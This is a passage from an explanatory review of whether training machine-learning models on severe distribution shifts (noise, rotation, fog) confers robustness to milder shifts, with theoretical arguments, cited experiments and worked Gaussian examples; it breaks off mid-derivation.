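# Does training on strongly shifted data make a model robust to milder shifts of the same type?

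## The question and what would count as a yes

A machine-learning model learns from a set of examples, its training data, and then has to handle new inputs. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training data and those inputs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. In one, a tumour detector learns from the tissue slides of a few hospitals and is then used at another hospital. In another, an animal classifier learns from photographs taken by one set of wildlife cameras and then labels photographs from new ones. On all ten datasets, standard training gave substantially worse results on the shifted data than on data like the training set.

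Many shifts change the inputs but not the correct labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an input x, does not. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian. These shifts vary in strength. Dusk is a milder shift than night, and thin mist is a milder shift than dense fog. The question is whether a model trained on the stronger shift will also handle the milder one.

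Whether training on strongly shifted data makes a model robust to milder shifts depends on the kind of shift. Sometimes it protects the model at every weaker level, but in other cases it helps little at those levels or leaves the model worse than one trained only on clean data. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested this directly and found that training on strong shifts made networks robust to milder ones for noise but not for rotation, using the same handwritten digits and the same networks. The other evidence comes from theoretical arguments on both sides and from experiments in image and speech recognition, signal recovery, adversarial training (where an attacker chooses the change to each input) and language models.

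### Type and degree

A shift type is one kind of change to the inputs, such as added noise, rotation or low light. The degree, or severity, of a shift is its position on a scale from 0, which is clean data, to the strongest version of that type.

Li and colleagues built two such scales from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Take an image of a 7. On the noise scale, a program adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and clips whatever falls outside that range. The standard deviation of the random amounts grows by 0.08 at each degree. At degree 1 the 7 looks a little grainy; at degree 10, where the standard deviation is 0.8, it stands in a field of heavy speckle. On the rotation scale the same 7 turns by a further 10° at each step, until it has turned by 80° and lies almost on its side. The stroke is as sharp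 as before, only somewhere else. Noise and rotation are two types, and the ten noise levels are ten degrees of one type. (Rotation has to stop well short of a half turn, because a 6 upside down is a 9, and then the right answer would change along with the input.)

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) popularized the division of shifts into types and levels with its ImageNet-C benchmark, which applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation images. The benchmark's rules tell users not to train on these corruptions. Ordinary ImageNet-C scores therefore can't show whether training on severe corruption makes a model robust to milder corruption of the same type, because that requires training at one level and testing at another.

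The question applies only to shifts that vary in degree. The tumour slides in *WILDS* don't qualify, because they come from five hospitals and no hospital is a milder version of another. Weather does vary in degree, but real photographs seldom differ only in weather. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to vary snow from light snowfall to fully covered objects, and compared the results with real photographs sorted by weather. In the real photographs, part of the accuracy loss came from differences in image quality, image size and noise unrelated to the weather. Shifts made in software avoid this problem. Li and colleagues, for example, made every degree of their test data from the same original images.

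### Degrees give an order and nothing more

Li and colleagues let the degrees take any values that keep the order, so numbering the noise levels 1, 2, 3 or 1, 10, 500 would make no difference to the question. The numbers don't measure how much harder the next level will be.

The steps on the noise scale are all 0.08, but they lower accuracy by different amounts. Small networks trained on clean digits and the mildest noise classified 77.8% of the images correctly at degree 4, 47.7% at degree 5 and 26.5% at degree 6. Accuracy therefore fell by 30 percentage points from degree 4 to degree 5 and by 21 from degree 5 to degree 6. The levels of ImageNet-C are uneven too. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports that one image classifier's accuracy was 79.4% on clean photographs and, averaged over the 15 corruption types, 70.5, 64.3, 59.1, 50.1 and 38.0% at levels 1 to 5. It fell by about 5 points from level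 2 to level 3 and by 12 from level 4 to level 5.

Accuracy sometimes barely changes over part of a severity scale. In the generated weather images of Dünkel and colleagues, a classifier's accuracy stayed near 95% up to a severity of 1.5 and began to fall from 2.0, with fog reducing it the most. How accuracy declines also depends on the type of shift. Failures increased gradually as snow increased, whereas most failures under a change to cartoon style appeared around a single point on the scale.

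The same level number therefore means different things for different types. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and their captions, and found that ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy from level 3, but its shot noise did so only from level 4. Its experiments leave out level 5 because the corruption there often hides the object. Images at the most severe levels may therefore contain little for a model to learn from in training.

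A measured distance between datasets is no more reliable as a guide to difficulty. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) ran two ready-made forecasting models on road-traffic data and scored each shift by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two sets of readings lie. In one dataset, the change from weekdays to weekends had the lowest score but raised one model's error by 29%. The change from peak to off-peak hours had the highest score, yet the error fell by about a third. This is partly because the models first rescale every stretch of data by its own mean and standard deviation. If all readings rise by the same amount b, the distance is |b|, but the forecast error does not change. Rescaling explains why large shifts can be harmless, but not why the weekend shift raised the error, and scoring the rescaled data instead predicted harm no better. Weekends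 and off-peak hours are also different types of shift, so the result does not show whether stronger shifts of one type are harder than milder ones.

### Why anyone would want severe data to be enough

Severe conditions, such as fog on the road, are often rare, and some are dangerous to record. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a synthetic driving dataset with graded fog, counts only about 1,000 fog images in ACDC, a collection of real driving scenes in bad conditions, and 101 in Foggy Driving, which researchers use for testing rather than training. Simulation helps, but it has limits. According to *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025), adding artificial fog to a real photograph requires knowing the distance to everything in the scene, and errors in those distances leave artefacts. The same paper argues that fully simulated scenes cannot replace real recordings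 where safety is at stake. More generally, Hodge and colleagues write that data at the edge of a system's intended operating conditions are expensive to collect and may be impossible to get.

Severe data is rare, which by itself is a reason not to depend on it. But one difficult collection might replace several. A developer who wants a detector to work in five densities of fog would otherwise need labelled recordings at all five. If training on the densest fog were enough, the developer would need only one set. Li and colleagues conclude that severe data can be enough for shifts that behave like noise, so robustness across the scale may take much less data. For shifts that behave like rotation, they conclude that a model may need training data from each degree at which it has to work.

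Training only on strongly shifted data saves little effort when a program can generate the shift, because anyone who can add heavy noise to an image can add light noise almost as easily. The question therefore matters most in practice for shifts that someone has to go out and record, which are also the hardest to grade and control in an experiment.

### Three ways to train

"Trained on severe data" can describe quite different arrangements.

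In severe-only training, every example is shifted to the same strong degree, so the training data include neither clean examples nor mild shifts. In clean-plus-severe training, which Li and colleagues used, the examples are either clean or shifted to one strong degree. The mild degrees then lie between two levels in the training data, which seems to make them easier to handle, although the rotation result shows that this doesn't guarantee robustness to them. In full-range training, the examples come from all degrees up to the strongest.

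Good results after training on the full range of severities cannot show that severe data are enough, because the training set also included mild data. Such training is still useful as a comparison, since it gives an idea of how well one model can do across the whole range when no severity is left out.

The amount of data also matters. Li and colleagues divided 60,000 images equally among the training degrees, so a clean-plus-severe model was trained on 30,000 clean images and a clean-only model on 60,000. When the total is fixed, adding severe examples means removing clean ones, which may by itself cause some loss on clean or nearly clean inputs. If an experimenter instead adds severe examples to the full clean set, part of any improvement may come from having more data.

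### Three standards for a yes

Strong-to-mild generalisation is how well a model performs at milder degrees of a shift after training at a stronger degree of the same type. Whether that performance counts as good depends on what it is compared with. Let A(s, t) be the accuracy of a model trained at degree s and tested at degree t, and let m be any degree milder than s.

- The floor standard asks for A(s, m) ≥ A(s, s): the model does at least as well at the milder degree as at its own training degree.
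- The gain standard asks for A(s, m) > A(0, m): the model does better at the milder degree than a model trained on clean data alone.
- The matching standard asks for A(s, m) ≥ A(m, m): the model does as well at the milder degree as a model trained at that degree. Training at the degree of the test is matched training.

A grid of training degree by test degree holds everything needed to check all of these. The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented.

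| Training data | Test at 0 (clean) | Test at 1 | Test at 2 | Test at 3 (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 0 (clean only) | 98 | 93 | 75 | 40 |
| Degree 1 | 97 | 96 | 86 | 58 |
| Degree 2 | 94 | 94 | 92 | 78 |
| Degree 3 (severe-only) | 89 | 88 | 87 | 84 |
| Degrees 0 and 3 (clean-plus-severe) | 97 | 91 | 86 | 83 |

Each row shows one model's results across the test degrees, and each column shows different models' results on the same test data. The floor standard compares entries within a row. The gain standard compares an entry with the one at the top of its column. The matching standard compares an entry with the matched model's entry in the same column. The matched models' entries are on the diagonal, at 98, 96, 92 and 84.

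The severe-only model reaches 88% accuracy at degree 1, above the 84% it reaches at degree 3, so it passes the floor standard. It fails the other two standards because the clean-only model reaches 93% on the same images and the matched model 96%. At degree 2, its 87% is far above the clean-only model's 75%, so it passes the gain standard, but it is still short of the matched model's 92%. Adding clean data to the severe data restores most of the accuracy on clean images, raising it from 89% to 97%, but the model is still two points below the clean-only model at degree 1.

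An average over the test degrees would hide these differences. The severe-only model averages 87% and the clean-only model 76.5%, so a single score would favour severe training even for a user whose inputs are nearly always at degree 0 or 1. Dünkel and colleagues found a similar problem with real models. As they moved photographs towards the style of a painting, one network was more accurate than the others at low severity but less accurate at high severity, and they recommend reporting accuracy at each level. Small gaps also call for some caution, because two training runs of the same network rarely give the same accuracy. Li and colleagues averaged 20 models for each choice of training degrees in their strong-to-mild comparison.

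The floor standard is the easiest to pass. Milder inputs are usually easier, and even a model that guessed at random among ten digits would pass, because it would score about 10% at every degree of shift. The standard is still useful in safety work, where developers of autonomous systems specify the conditions within which they vouch for a system, such as a maximum amount of rain. If the floor standard holds for rain, and accuracy in the heaviest permitted rain is acceptable, then accuracy in lighter rain is acceptable too. The gain standard helps developers decide whether to include severe data in the training set at all when most use takes place in mild conditions. A developer who hopes to skip the mild recordings without losing accuracy needs the model to meet the matching standard.

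## Theoretical arguments that severe training should cover milder shifts

Training on severe shifts should make a model robust to milder ones if a model that gets the hardest inputs right must also get the easier ones right. Four arguments support this idea, but they rest on different assumptions, and none works for every type of shift.

### A guarantee for large changes includes small ones

Suppose an attacker may change an input x by any amount δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation radius. The permitted changes fill a ball around x. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, define the robust risk of a classifier ŷ as the probability that at least one change in the ball produces a wrong label:

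R(ε) = Pr{ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

For a smaller radius ε′, every change of size at most ε′ is also a change of size at most ε. The stronger attacker can therefore make every change the weaker one can, so R(ε′) ≤ R(ε). Similarly, for any measure of loss, an upper bound that holds for every change within ε also holds for every change within ε′. This argument needs no assumption about the model or the data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends using the inequality to catch mistakes, because an attack that succeeds less often at a larger radius is probably faulty.

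The guarantee depends on training covering the whole ball, and training at one strong level of noise covers only a thin part of it. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ moves an image with n pixel values by a distance close to σ√n. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates this distance for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. At σ = 0.1, the noisy versions of a photograph lie about 5.54 from the original, and at half that noise they lie about 2.77 away. The distances at each level typically vary by less than 0.1, so the two sets of noisy images form separate shells around the original. Training on the outer shell provides no examples from the inner one, and a classifier could in principle be right everywhere on the outer shell and wrong everywhere inside it.

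Drawing random changes from the full ball produces very few mild examples. According to a bound in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), a random point in a ball of radius r in n dimensions lies within δ of the surface with probability at least 1 − e^(−δn/r). For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and a radius of 7, fewer than 2 draws in 100,000 land more than 0.1 below the surface. To get mild examples, a developer has to vary the severity. Ford and colleagues did this by drawing σ at random between 0 and an upper limit, which is full-range training.

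Low error under heavy Gaussian noise limits the error under light noise, but for images the limit is too loose to be useful. If the input has n values, the density of the lighter noise is at most (σ_severe/σ_mild)^n times that of the heavier noise, so the error rate can grow by at most this factor. With a single value and a noise ratio of 2, an error of 2% under heavy noise means at most 4% under light noise. With the same ratio, the factor for a CIFAR-10 image is 2^3,072, because the image has 3,072 values.

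A guarantee over the whole ball may still allow a high error rate. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that gives every input the same label has a robust risk of 50% at every radius. Dobriban and colleagues describe a less trivial case with three classes on a line, where the middle class makes up 30% of the examples. A classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower robust risk than the classifier that is most accurate on clean data. The first classifier's robust risk is no higher at smaller radii, consistent with the argument, but it misclassifies every example of the middle class even on clean data.

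### Aligning the most severe images with clean ones

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Corruption-Agnostic Robust Domain Adaptation*, argue that training at the edge is enough if the network keeps the severities in order internally. An image classifier first converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then chooses a label from them. Let d(t) be the distance between the features of a clean image and the features of the same image at severity t. Their argument has four steps:

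1. Assume that d(t) rises with t.
2. Then 0 ≤ d(t) ≤ d(t_max) at every severity t up to the greatest, t_max.
3. Train the network to bring the features of the most severe version onto those of the clean image, so that d(t_max) approaches 0.
4. All the smaller distances then approach 0 as well, and every version of the image gets the label of the clean one.

(A network could also reach zero by giving all images the same features. The training loss that Xu and colleagues use discourages this by pushing the features of different images apart.)

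They checked the ordering with four ResNet-50 models, a standard image classifier, on photographs of everyday objects with the five ImageNet-C levels of Gaussian noise. One model was trained on clean images, one on a random mix of clean images and all five levels, one on clean images and level 5, and one on level 5 alone. For the two mixed sets, training also pulled the features of noisy images towards those of the clean originals. In all four models, the distance between noisy and clean features rose with severity. The model trained on clean images and level 5 matters most here, because level 5 was still the farthest from the clean images even though it was the only level that training had pulled towards them.

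This is evidence for the ordering under Gaussian noise, the only corruption compared, but the comparison measures distances, not accuracy at each level. Level 5 was the farthest away, so training had not brought its distance to zero. Another experiment in the paper, which used the same kind of alignment with a corruption known in advance, also suggests that a gap remained. The error was 27.8% under the strongest Gaussian noise and 21.2% on clean images. If the features had coincided, the two rates should have been about equal.

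Xu and colleagues offer some more direct support for training at the edge of the allowed range. Their method searches for an artificial change to each image, up to a fixed size, and aligns the changed image with the original. Large search steps, which reach the maximum size, gave a corruption error of 48.0 to 49.6%, while smaller steps, which can stop short of it, gave 51.6 and 52.8%. But this score averages over 15 corruptions and all five severities, so the error at mild severities could have risen even though the average fell.

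Predictions can stay the same even if the distance is above zero. Suppose that the features at level 5 lie within a distance η of the clean ones. If the ordering holds, so do the features at levels 1 to 4. Any image whose clean features are more than η from the decision boundary then keeps its predicted label at every level, but the label may change for images closer to the boundary.

The ordering is a more serious weakness, because training changes the network in which the ordering has to hold. Training on clean and severely shifted data constrains the distance only at the two ends of the scale, so the distance can still rise in between, even if it is close to zero at both ends. Li and colleagues found that robustness to large rotations did not guarantee robustness to smaller ones. Some adversarially trained networks also resist the full perturbation but fail at smaller ones.

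Perfect alignment would also limit accuracy on clean images when the shift destroys information. If a clean image and its noisiest version have identical features, those features can contain only the information that survives in the noisiest version, so accuracy would be no better on clean images than on the noisiest ones. Akdemir (2025) calls this the invariance trap in *Le Cam Distortion*. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, an ordinary classifier scored 81.0% on clean photographs and 17.5% on blurred and noisy ones. CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate images in both directions between two sets, raised the score on the degraded photographs to 34.7% but lowered the score on clean ones to 46.3%.

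Unlike CycleGAN, the alignment method of Xu and colleagues pairs each changed image with its own original. It raised average accuracy on clean images from 68.4% to 70.1% with one base model and left it almost unchanged with another, so partial alignment can be harmless. For noise, however, complete alignment means giving up detail that clean images have. Rotation loses almost no detail, so complete alignment would do little harm there.

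### Turning a mild input into a severe one

If a model was trained only on images with Gaussian noise of variance σ_severe², and a new image has Gaussian noise of a smaller variance σ_mild², the user can add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ_severe² − σ_mild² before running the model. Variances of independent noise add up, so the resulting image has the same distribution as the training data, and the model is as accurate on it as on images that had the severe noise to begin with.

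On Li and colleagues' digit scale, noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 at degree 5 and 0.8 at degree 10. Moving a digit from degree 5 to degree 10 takes extra noise with a variance of 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48, or a standard deviation of about 0.69. A digit rotated by 30° needs another 50° in the same direction to match the data of a model trained at 80°. The match is not quite exact for noisy digits, because adding noise after clipping gives a different result from adding it before.

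The user has to know the degree of the input, although for noise a rough estimate is often enough. If the user assumes a digit is at degree 5 and adds noise of 0.69, but the digit is at degree 2, the total is 0.71, which is nearly degree 9. For rotation, the full error remains. If the user mistakes a digit at 20° for one at 30°, it ends up at 70° instead of 80°. Some shifts, such as fog in a photograph, are hard to increase at all.

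The general form of this argument comes from statistics. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats an experiment as a set of probability distributions over results, one for each possible state of the world. For an image classifier, the state is the correct label and the result is the image. Experiment α is more informative than experiment β if any risk attainable with β is also attainable with α, whatever the losses from wrong decisions. Blackwell proved that α is more informative than β if a random procedure can turn a result of α into one with the same distribution as a result of β, without using the true state. Someone with a result of α can run the procedure and then decide as they would with β.

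He proved the converse for two possible states. Sherman and Stein then covered experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. *Coding Theorems for Noisy Permutation Channels* (2020) gives the combined theorem for communication channels. One channel is a degraded version of another exactly when its lowest achievable average loss is at least as high as the other's for every loss function and all prior probabilities of the inputs.

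Akdemir gives a version for imperfect simulation, in which the simulated severe inputs differ from real ones by at most ε in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The lowest worst-case error rate attainable with the better data is then at most ε higher than with the poorer data. If a user could simulate the clipped digits to within 0.02, this error rate would therefore be at most two percentage points higher with the better data.

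Blackwell's theorem is about the best decisions that each kind of data allows. It shows that some rule does at least as well on mild inputs as the best rule does on severe ones. Adding noise and then running the severe-trained model is a way to carry the severe-level accuracy over. The theorem gives no such assurance when the user runs that model directly on the mild input. (Randomized smoothing, a way of certifying robustness, also adds noise at test time.)

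An observation with less noise is not always more informative, even when the noise keeps the same shape. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2025) cites a 1955 result by Boll that applies when the observation is the true value plus noise. The weaker noise then dominates the stronger one in Blackwell's sense only if the stronger noise equals the weaker noise plus something independent. For example, uniform noise, which is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, can be widened from the range −1 to 1 to the range −2 to 2 by tossing a coin and adding or subtracting 1. No independent addition can widen it to the range −1.5 to 1.5, because the wider range must be a whole-number multiple of the narrower one.

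The stronger noise can then be more useful. Suppose the true value is a whole number, equally likely to be any in a long range, and the task is to tell whether it is odd or even. The reading is 7.2. With uniform noise between −1 and 1, the true value is 7 or 8, so odd and even are equally likely. With uniform noise between −1.5 and 1.5, it is 6, 7 or 8, so "even" is right two times out of three. The task is artificial, but it shows that a lower severity rating is not enough for the degradation argument to hold. Gaussian noise meets the requirement at every pair of levels. It belongs to a class that *Contribution to the theory of Pitman estimators* (2013) calls self-decomposable, in which the noise at any scale equals a scaled-down copy of itself plus an independent remainder.

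### When the same rule is best at every severity

Adding noise to a mild input discards information. This step is unnecessary in some problems because the best rule does not depend on the severity of the shift.

Consider two equally common classes whose examples scatter around the means μ and −μ with the same variance σ² in every direction. The best rule assigns x to the class under which x is more probable. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

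(‖x + μ‖² − ‖x − μ‖²) / 2σ² = 2(x·μ) / σ²

Only the sign of this quantity matters, and σ² does not affect the sign, so the boundary runs halfway between the two means at every noise level. This is the centroid rule, which assigns an input to the class whose average training example is closest to it. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs increases σ² but does not move the means. A model that finds the best boundary under heavy noise has therefore also found the best boundary under light noise.

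The error still depends on the noise and equals Φ(−‖μ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With ‖μ‖ = 2, the error is 15.9% at σ = 2 and 2.3% at σ = 1, and no other rule does better at either noise level.

Heavy noise makes the boundary harder to find. The estimate of a class mean from N examples has a variance of σ²/N in each direction, so doubling the noise level σ requires four times as many examples for the same precision.

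Dobriban and colleagues proved a similar result for attacks. For two such classes with σ = 1, and an attacker who can move an input by up to ε in any direction, the rule that is best without an attack is also the best robust rule at every ε below ‖μ‖. With ‖μ‖ = 2, its robust risk is 15.9% at ε = 1 and 6.7% at ε = 0.5. The nested-set argument alone implies only that the risk at ε = 0.5 is at most 15.9%.

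The result depends on the classes being equally common. If 20% of examples belong to the positive class, the best rule predicts that class when x·μ is above (σ²/2) ln 4. This threshold is 0.69 at σ = 1 and 2.77 at σ = 2, so a model trained under the heavier noise predicts the positive class too rarely under the lighter noise. Attacks have a similar effect. With the same 20% share and ‖μ‖ = 1, the best threshold doubles from 0.69 to 1.39 as ε goes from 0 to 0.5.

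The spread also has to be the same in every direction. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) starts from the standard result that the best weights on the inputs are Σ⁻¹μ for a general covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the examples of each class vary in each direction. Suppose the class averages differ by the same amount on two measurements, but the variances of the measurements are 0.1 and 1. The best rule gives the less variable measurement ten times the weight of the other. Adding noise of variance 10 to both raises the variances to 10.1 and 11, so the best weights become nearly equal. Handwritten digits vary far more in some pixels than in others, so an exact shared rule is unlikely for them.

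### Which standard each argument can deliver

By the nested-set argument, a model's robust accuracy over a small perturbation ball is at least as high as over a larger ball that contains it. This applies to the trained model without extra processing, but only if the model is robust throughout the larger ball, not just on its surface.

Degrading the inputs also meets the floor standard, if the model and the added noise are treated as one system. In the invented grid of accuracies above, the severe-only model scores 84% at degree 3, where it was trained. Degrading every input to degree 3 would therefore give 84% at degrees 1 and 2 as well, slightly less than the 88% and 87% that the model scores there without added noise. Meeting the floor standard also means meeting the gain standard wherever the clean-only model scores below the severe-level accuracy. This holds at degree 2, where the clean-only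 model scores 75%, but not at degree 1, where it scores 93%.

Complete edge alignment would make accuracy equal at all degrees of shift, which would meet the floor standard and, under the same condition, the gain standard. It could meet the matching standard only if the severe shift preserved everything relevant to the label.

If the same rule is best for clean data and for every severity of shift, a model trained on severely shifted data will meet the floor and matching standards, given enough training data, but not the gain standard, because a model trained only on clean data would learn the same boundary.

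## Why the best rule for a severe shift can be the wrong rule for a mild one

As in the covariance example above, adding equal noise to a precise measurement and an imprecise one brings their best weights closer together. A model trained under heavy noise uses those same weights on mildly shifted inputs, where the precise measurement is still very informative and should get more weight. A small example with two features shows how much accuracy the model can lose as a result.

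### A precise feature and a vague one

Suppose there are two equally common classes, plus and minus, and each example has two measurements. Both measurements average +1 in the plus class and −1 in the minus class. Within each class, they are independent and normally distributed. The first is precise, with a variance of 0.04, and the second is imprecise, with a variance of 4. The shift adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each measurement, so the variances become 0.04 + σ² and 4 + σ².

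A linear rule multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the two results and predicts plus if the total is above zero. The best weights are proportional to one over the variance:

w₁ = 1/(0.04 + σ²), w₂ = 1/(4 + σ²)

Only the ratio of the two weights affects the predictions. On clean data the weights are 25 and 0.25, a ratio of 100 to 1. At σ² = 4 they are 1/4.04 = 0.248 and 1/8 = 0.125, a ratio of 1.98 to 1.

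The accuracy of any pair of weights follows from the distribution of the total. For an example from the plus class, the total has mean w₁ + w₂ and variance w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances at the noise level of the test. The rule is right when the total is positive, so

accuracy = Φ((w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂))

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By symmetry the minus class gives the same result. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) uses the same step, reducing each observation to a single normally distributed number, to derive the error for two classes with equal variance in every direction.

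Now test at mild noise, σ² = 0.25, where v₁ = 0.29 and v₂ = 4.25:

- The rule fitted at σ² = 4 has weights 1.98 and 1. The total has mean 2.98 and variance 1.98² × 0.29 + 4.25 = 5.39, or a standard deviation of 2.32. The accuracy is Φ(1.284) = 90.0%.
- The rule fitted on clean data has weights 100 and 1. The mean is 101, the variance is 100² × 0.29 + 4.25 = 2,904 and the standard deviation is 53.9. The accuracy is Φ(1.874) = 97.0%.
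- The matched rule, fitted at σ² = 0.25, has a ratio of 4.25/0.29, or 14.7 to 1. Its accuracy is Φ(1.919) = 97.3%.

The same calculation at other noise levels gives the table below, with accuracies in per cent.

| Rule | Weight ratio | σ² = 0 (clean) | σ² = 0.25 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on clean data | 100 : 1 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 83.9 | 69.2 |
| Fitted at σ² = 4 | 1.98 : 1 | 92.8 | 90.0 | 83.9 | 72.9 |
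| Fitted on half clean data, half σ² = 4 | 2.94 : 1 | 97.1 | 93.5 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| Matched to the test level | varies | 100.0 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 72.9 |
| Equal weights | 1 : 1 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 71.8 |

The severe rule meets the floor standard, because its accuracy rises from 72.9% at the noise level it was trained on to 90.0% at σ² = 0.25. Any linear rule that beats chance would also meet it here, because reducing the noise shrinks the variance of the total without changing its mean, which raises accuracy.

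The severe rule fails the gain standard at σ² = 0.25, where it makes more than three times as many errors as the rule fitted on clean data. Severe training reduces accuracy until the noise variance reaches about 1, where the two rules are equally accurate, and improves it above that level. The severe rule also fails the matching standard at every level milder than σ² = 4.

The rule that is best for the severe shift gives the precise feature too little weight under a mild one. A feature's value for telling the classes apart is its squared mean divided by its variance, which for these features is 1/variance. Noise at σ² = 4 cuts the precise feature's value by 99%, from 25 to 0.248, but only halves the vague feature's value, from 0.25 to 0.125. The best rule at that noise level therefore gives the precise feature about twice the weight of the vague one. At σ² = 0.25, the precise feature is worth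 almost 15 times as much as the vague one, but the severe rule still gives it only twice the weight.

Training on a severe shift produces the wrong rule for a mild one when the shift changes how reliable the features are relative to one another. Severity alone is not enough. If the two features had the same variance, the ratio would be 1 to 1 at every noise level, as with the classes that spread equally in all directions. The ratio would also stay fixed if the noise on each feature were proportional to that feature's own variance. For example, noise variances of 4 and 400 would raise the totals to 4.04 and 404 and leave the ratio at 100 to 1. A rule fitted under that noise would also be the best rule on clean data, even though the noise is far stronger than in the table.

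Adding clean data to the training set recovers part of the loss. The third row of the table gives the result for a linear rule fitted by least squares to equal amounts of clean and severe data. The average variances in that mixture are 2.04 and 6, so the ratio is 2.94 to 1, and the accuracy at σ² = 0.25 is 93.5%, still below the clean-only rule's 97.0%. Clean-plus-severe training may work better for neural networks than it does here. A linear rule uses the same weights for every input, whereas a network can respond differently to inputs that look noisy and inputs that look clean, and an image has hundreds of pixels from which to judge the noise.

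### Noise as a penalty on large weights

Least squares shows in one line how noisy training data push the weights together. If n is the added noise and y is the label, coded as +1 or −1, the average squared error is

E[(y − w·(x + n))²] = E[(y − w·x)²] + σ²(w₁² + w₂²)

Training with noise is therefore equivalent to ridge regression on clean data, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty is greatest for the largest weight, which belongs to the precise feature. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) extends the equivalence to models that first pass their inputs through nonlinear features. As the number of noisy copies grows, Gaussian noise on the inputs of these models acts as a weighted ridge penalty that depends on the features, the activation function and the noise variance.

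Worst-case changes can have a similar effect. For Gaussian classes, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proves that training against an attacker leaves the learned means unchanged but adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the learned covariance, along with other terms. The noise in the example also adds the same amount to every variance. A classifier trained against an attacker can align more closely with the direction from one class mean to the other than an ordinary classifier does.

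Training on a severe shift also distorts a model's predicted probabilities under a milder one. For an input that measures +1 on both features, the correct probability of the plus class at σ² = 0.25 is 99.9%, but the rule fitted at σ² = 4 gives 68%.

*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) found the same problem in simulations of models that predict patients' risk. Logistic regressions with a single predictor were fitted to imprecise measurements and tested on more precise ones. The c-statistic, the probability that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who does not, rose from 0.655 to 0.745. The models ranked patients as well as models fitted to precise measurements, since a single predictor leaves no relative weights to get wrong. But the predicted risks were far too close to the average. The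 median calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread as widely as they should be, was 3.1. A developer who relies on a model's confidence, for instance to decide when a person should check its output, could therefore be misled under a mild shift even where the accuracy is good.

### Neural networks under heavy corruption

As σ² grows, the ratio of the weights in the example approaches 1, falling from 1.98 at σ² = 4 to 1.04 at σ² = 100. The class means differ by 2 on both features, so equal weights point along the difference between the means, and the limiting rule is the centroid rule. The bottom row of the table shows that this rule is 84.0% accurate on clean data, where the clean-only rule is almost never wrong.

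Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, show that neural networks approach the same limit. They started with an experiment on three collections of small greyscale images: MNIST digits, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and the Japanese characters of KMNIST. They replaced each pixel of the training images, with probability p, by a random brightness, but kept the labels correct and the test images clean. At p = 0.75, a person can hardly recognise anything in the training images, but networks with three hidden layers of 128 units still classified roughly 80 to 90% of clean digits correctly, and 70 to 80% of clean images in the other two collections. Accuracy fell to the 10% expected from random guessing only as p came close to 1.

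To explain this, they analysed fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer before. When such a network is infinitely wide and training minimises the squared error, its predictions equal those of a kernel method, which bases its output on the similarity between inputs. The output for class i on a clean test image x\* is

f_i(x\*) = Θ(x\*, training set) · Θ(training set, training set)⁻¹ · y_i

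where Θ holds the similarities and y_i is a list with a 1 for each training image in class i and a 0 for each of the others. The similarities depend on the images only through their overlaps. The overlap of two images is the product of their pixel values, averaged over all pixels, after each clean image has been rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

The derivation expands this formula around pure noise:

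1. At p = 1 the training images contain only noise. On average, every pair of them overlaps equally, so exchanging any two images changes nothing. Apart from random fluctuations, all classes then get the same output.
2. Let a small share of the signal, 1 − p, survive. The overlap between x\* and a training image now rises by 1 − p times the overlap between x\* and the clean version of that image. To the same order, changes in the overlaps among the training images do not help to separate the classes.
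3. Each layer of the network rescales this small change. Because the training images were interchangeable at the start, the factor is the same for all of them. Depth and activation function therefore affect only the size of the change.
4. The same symmetry fixes the form of the inverse matrix, which removes whatever is common to all classes. For class i, this leaves the overlap between x\* and the average image of the class, minus the overlap with the average of all images.

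For d pixels, N training images and C equally large classes, the output is approximately

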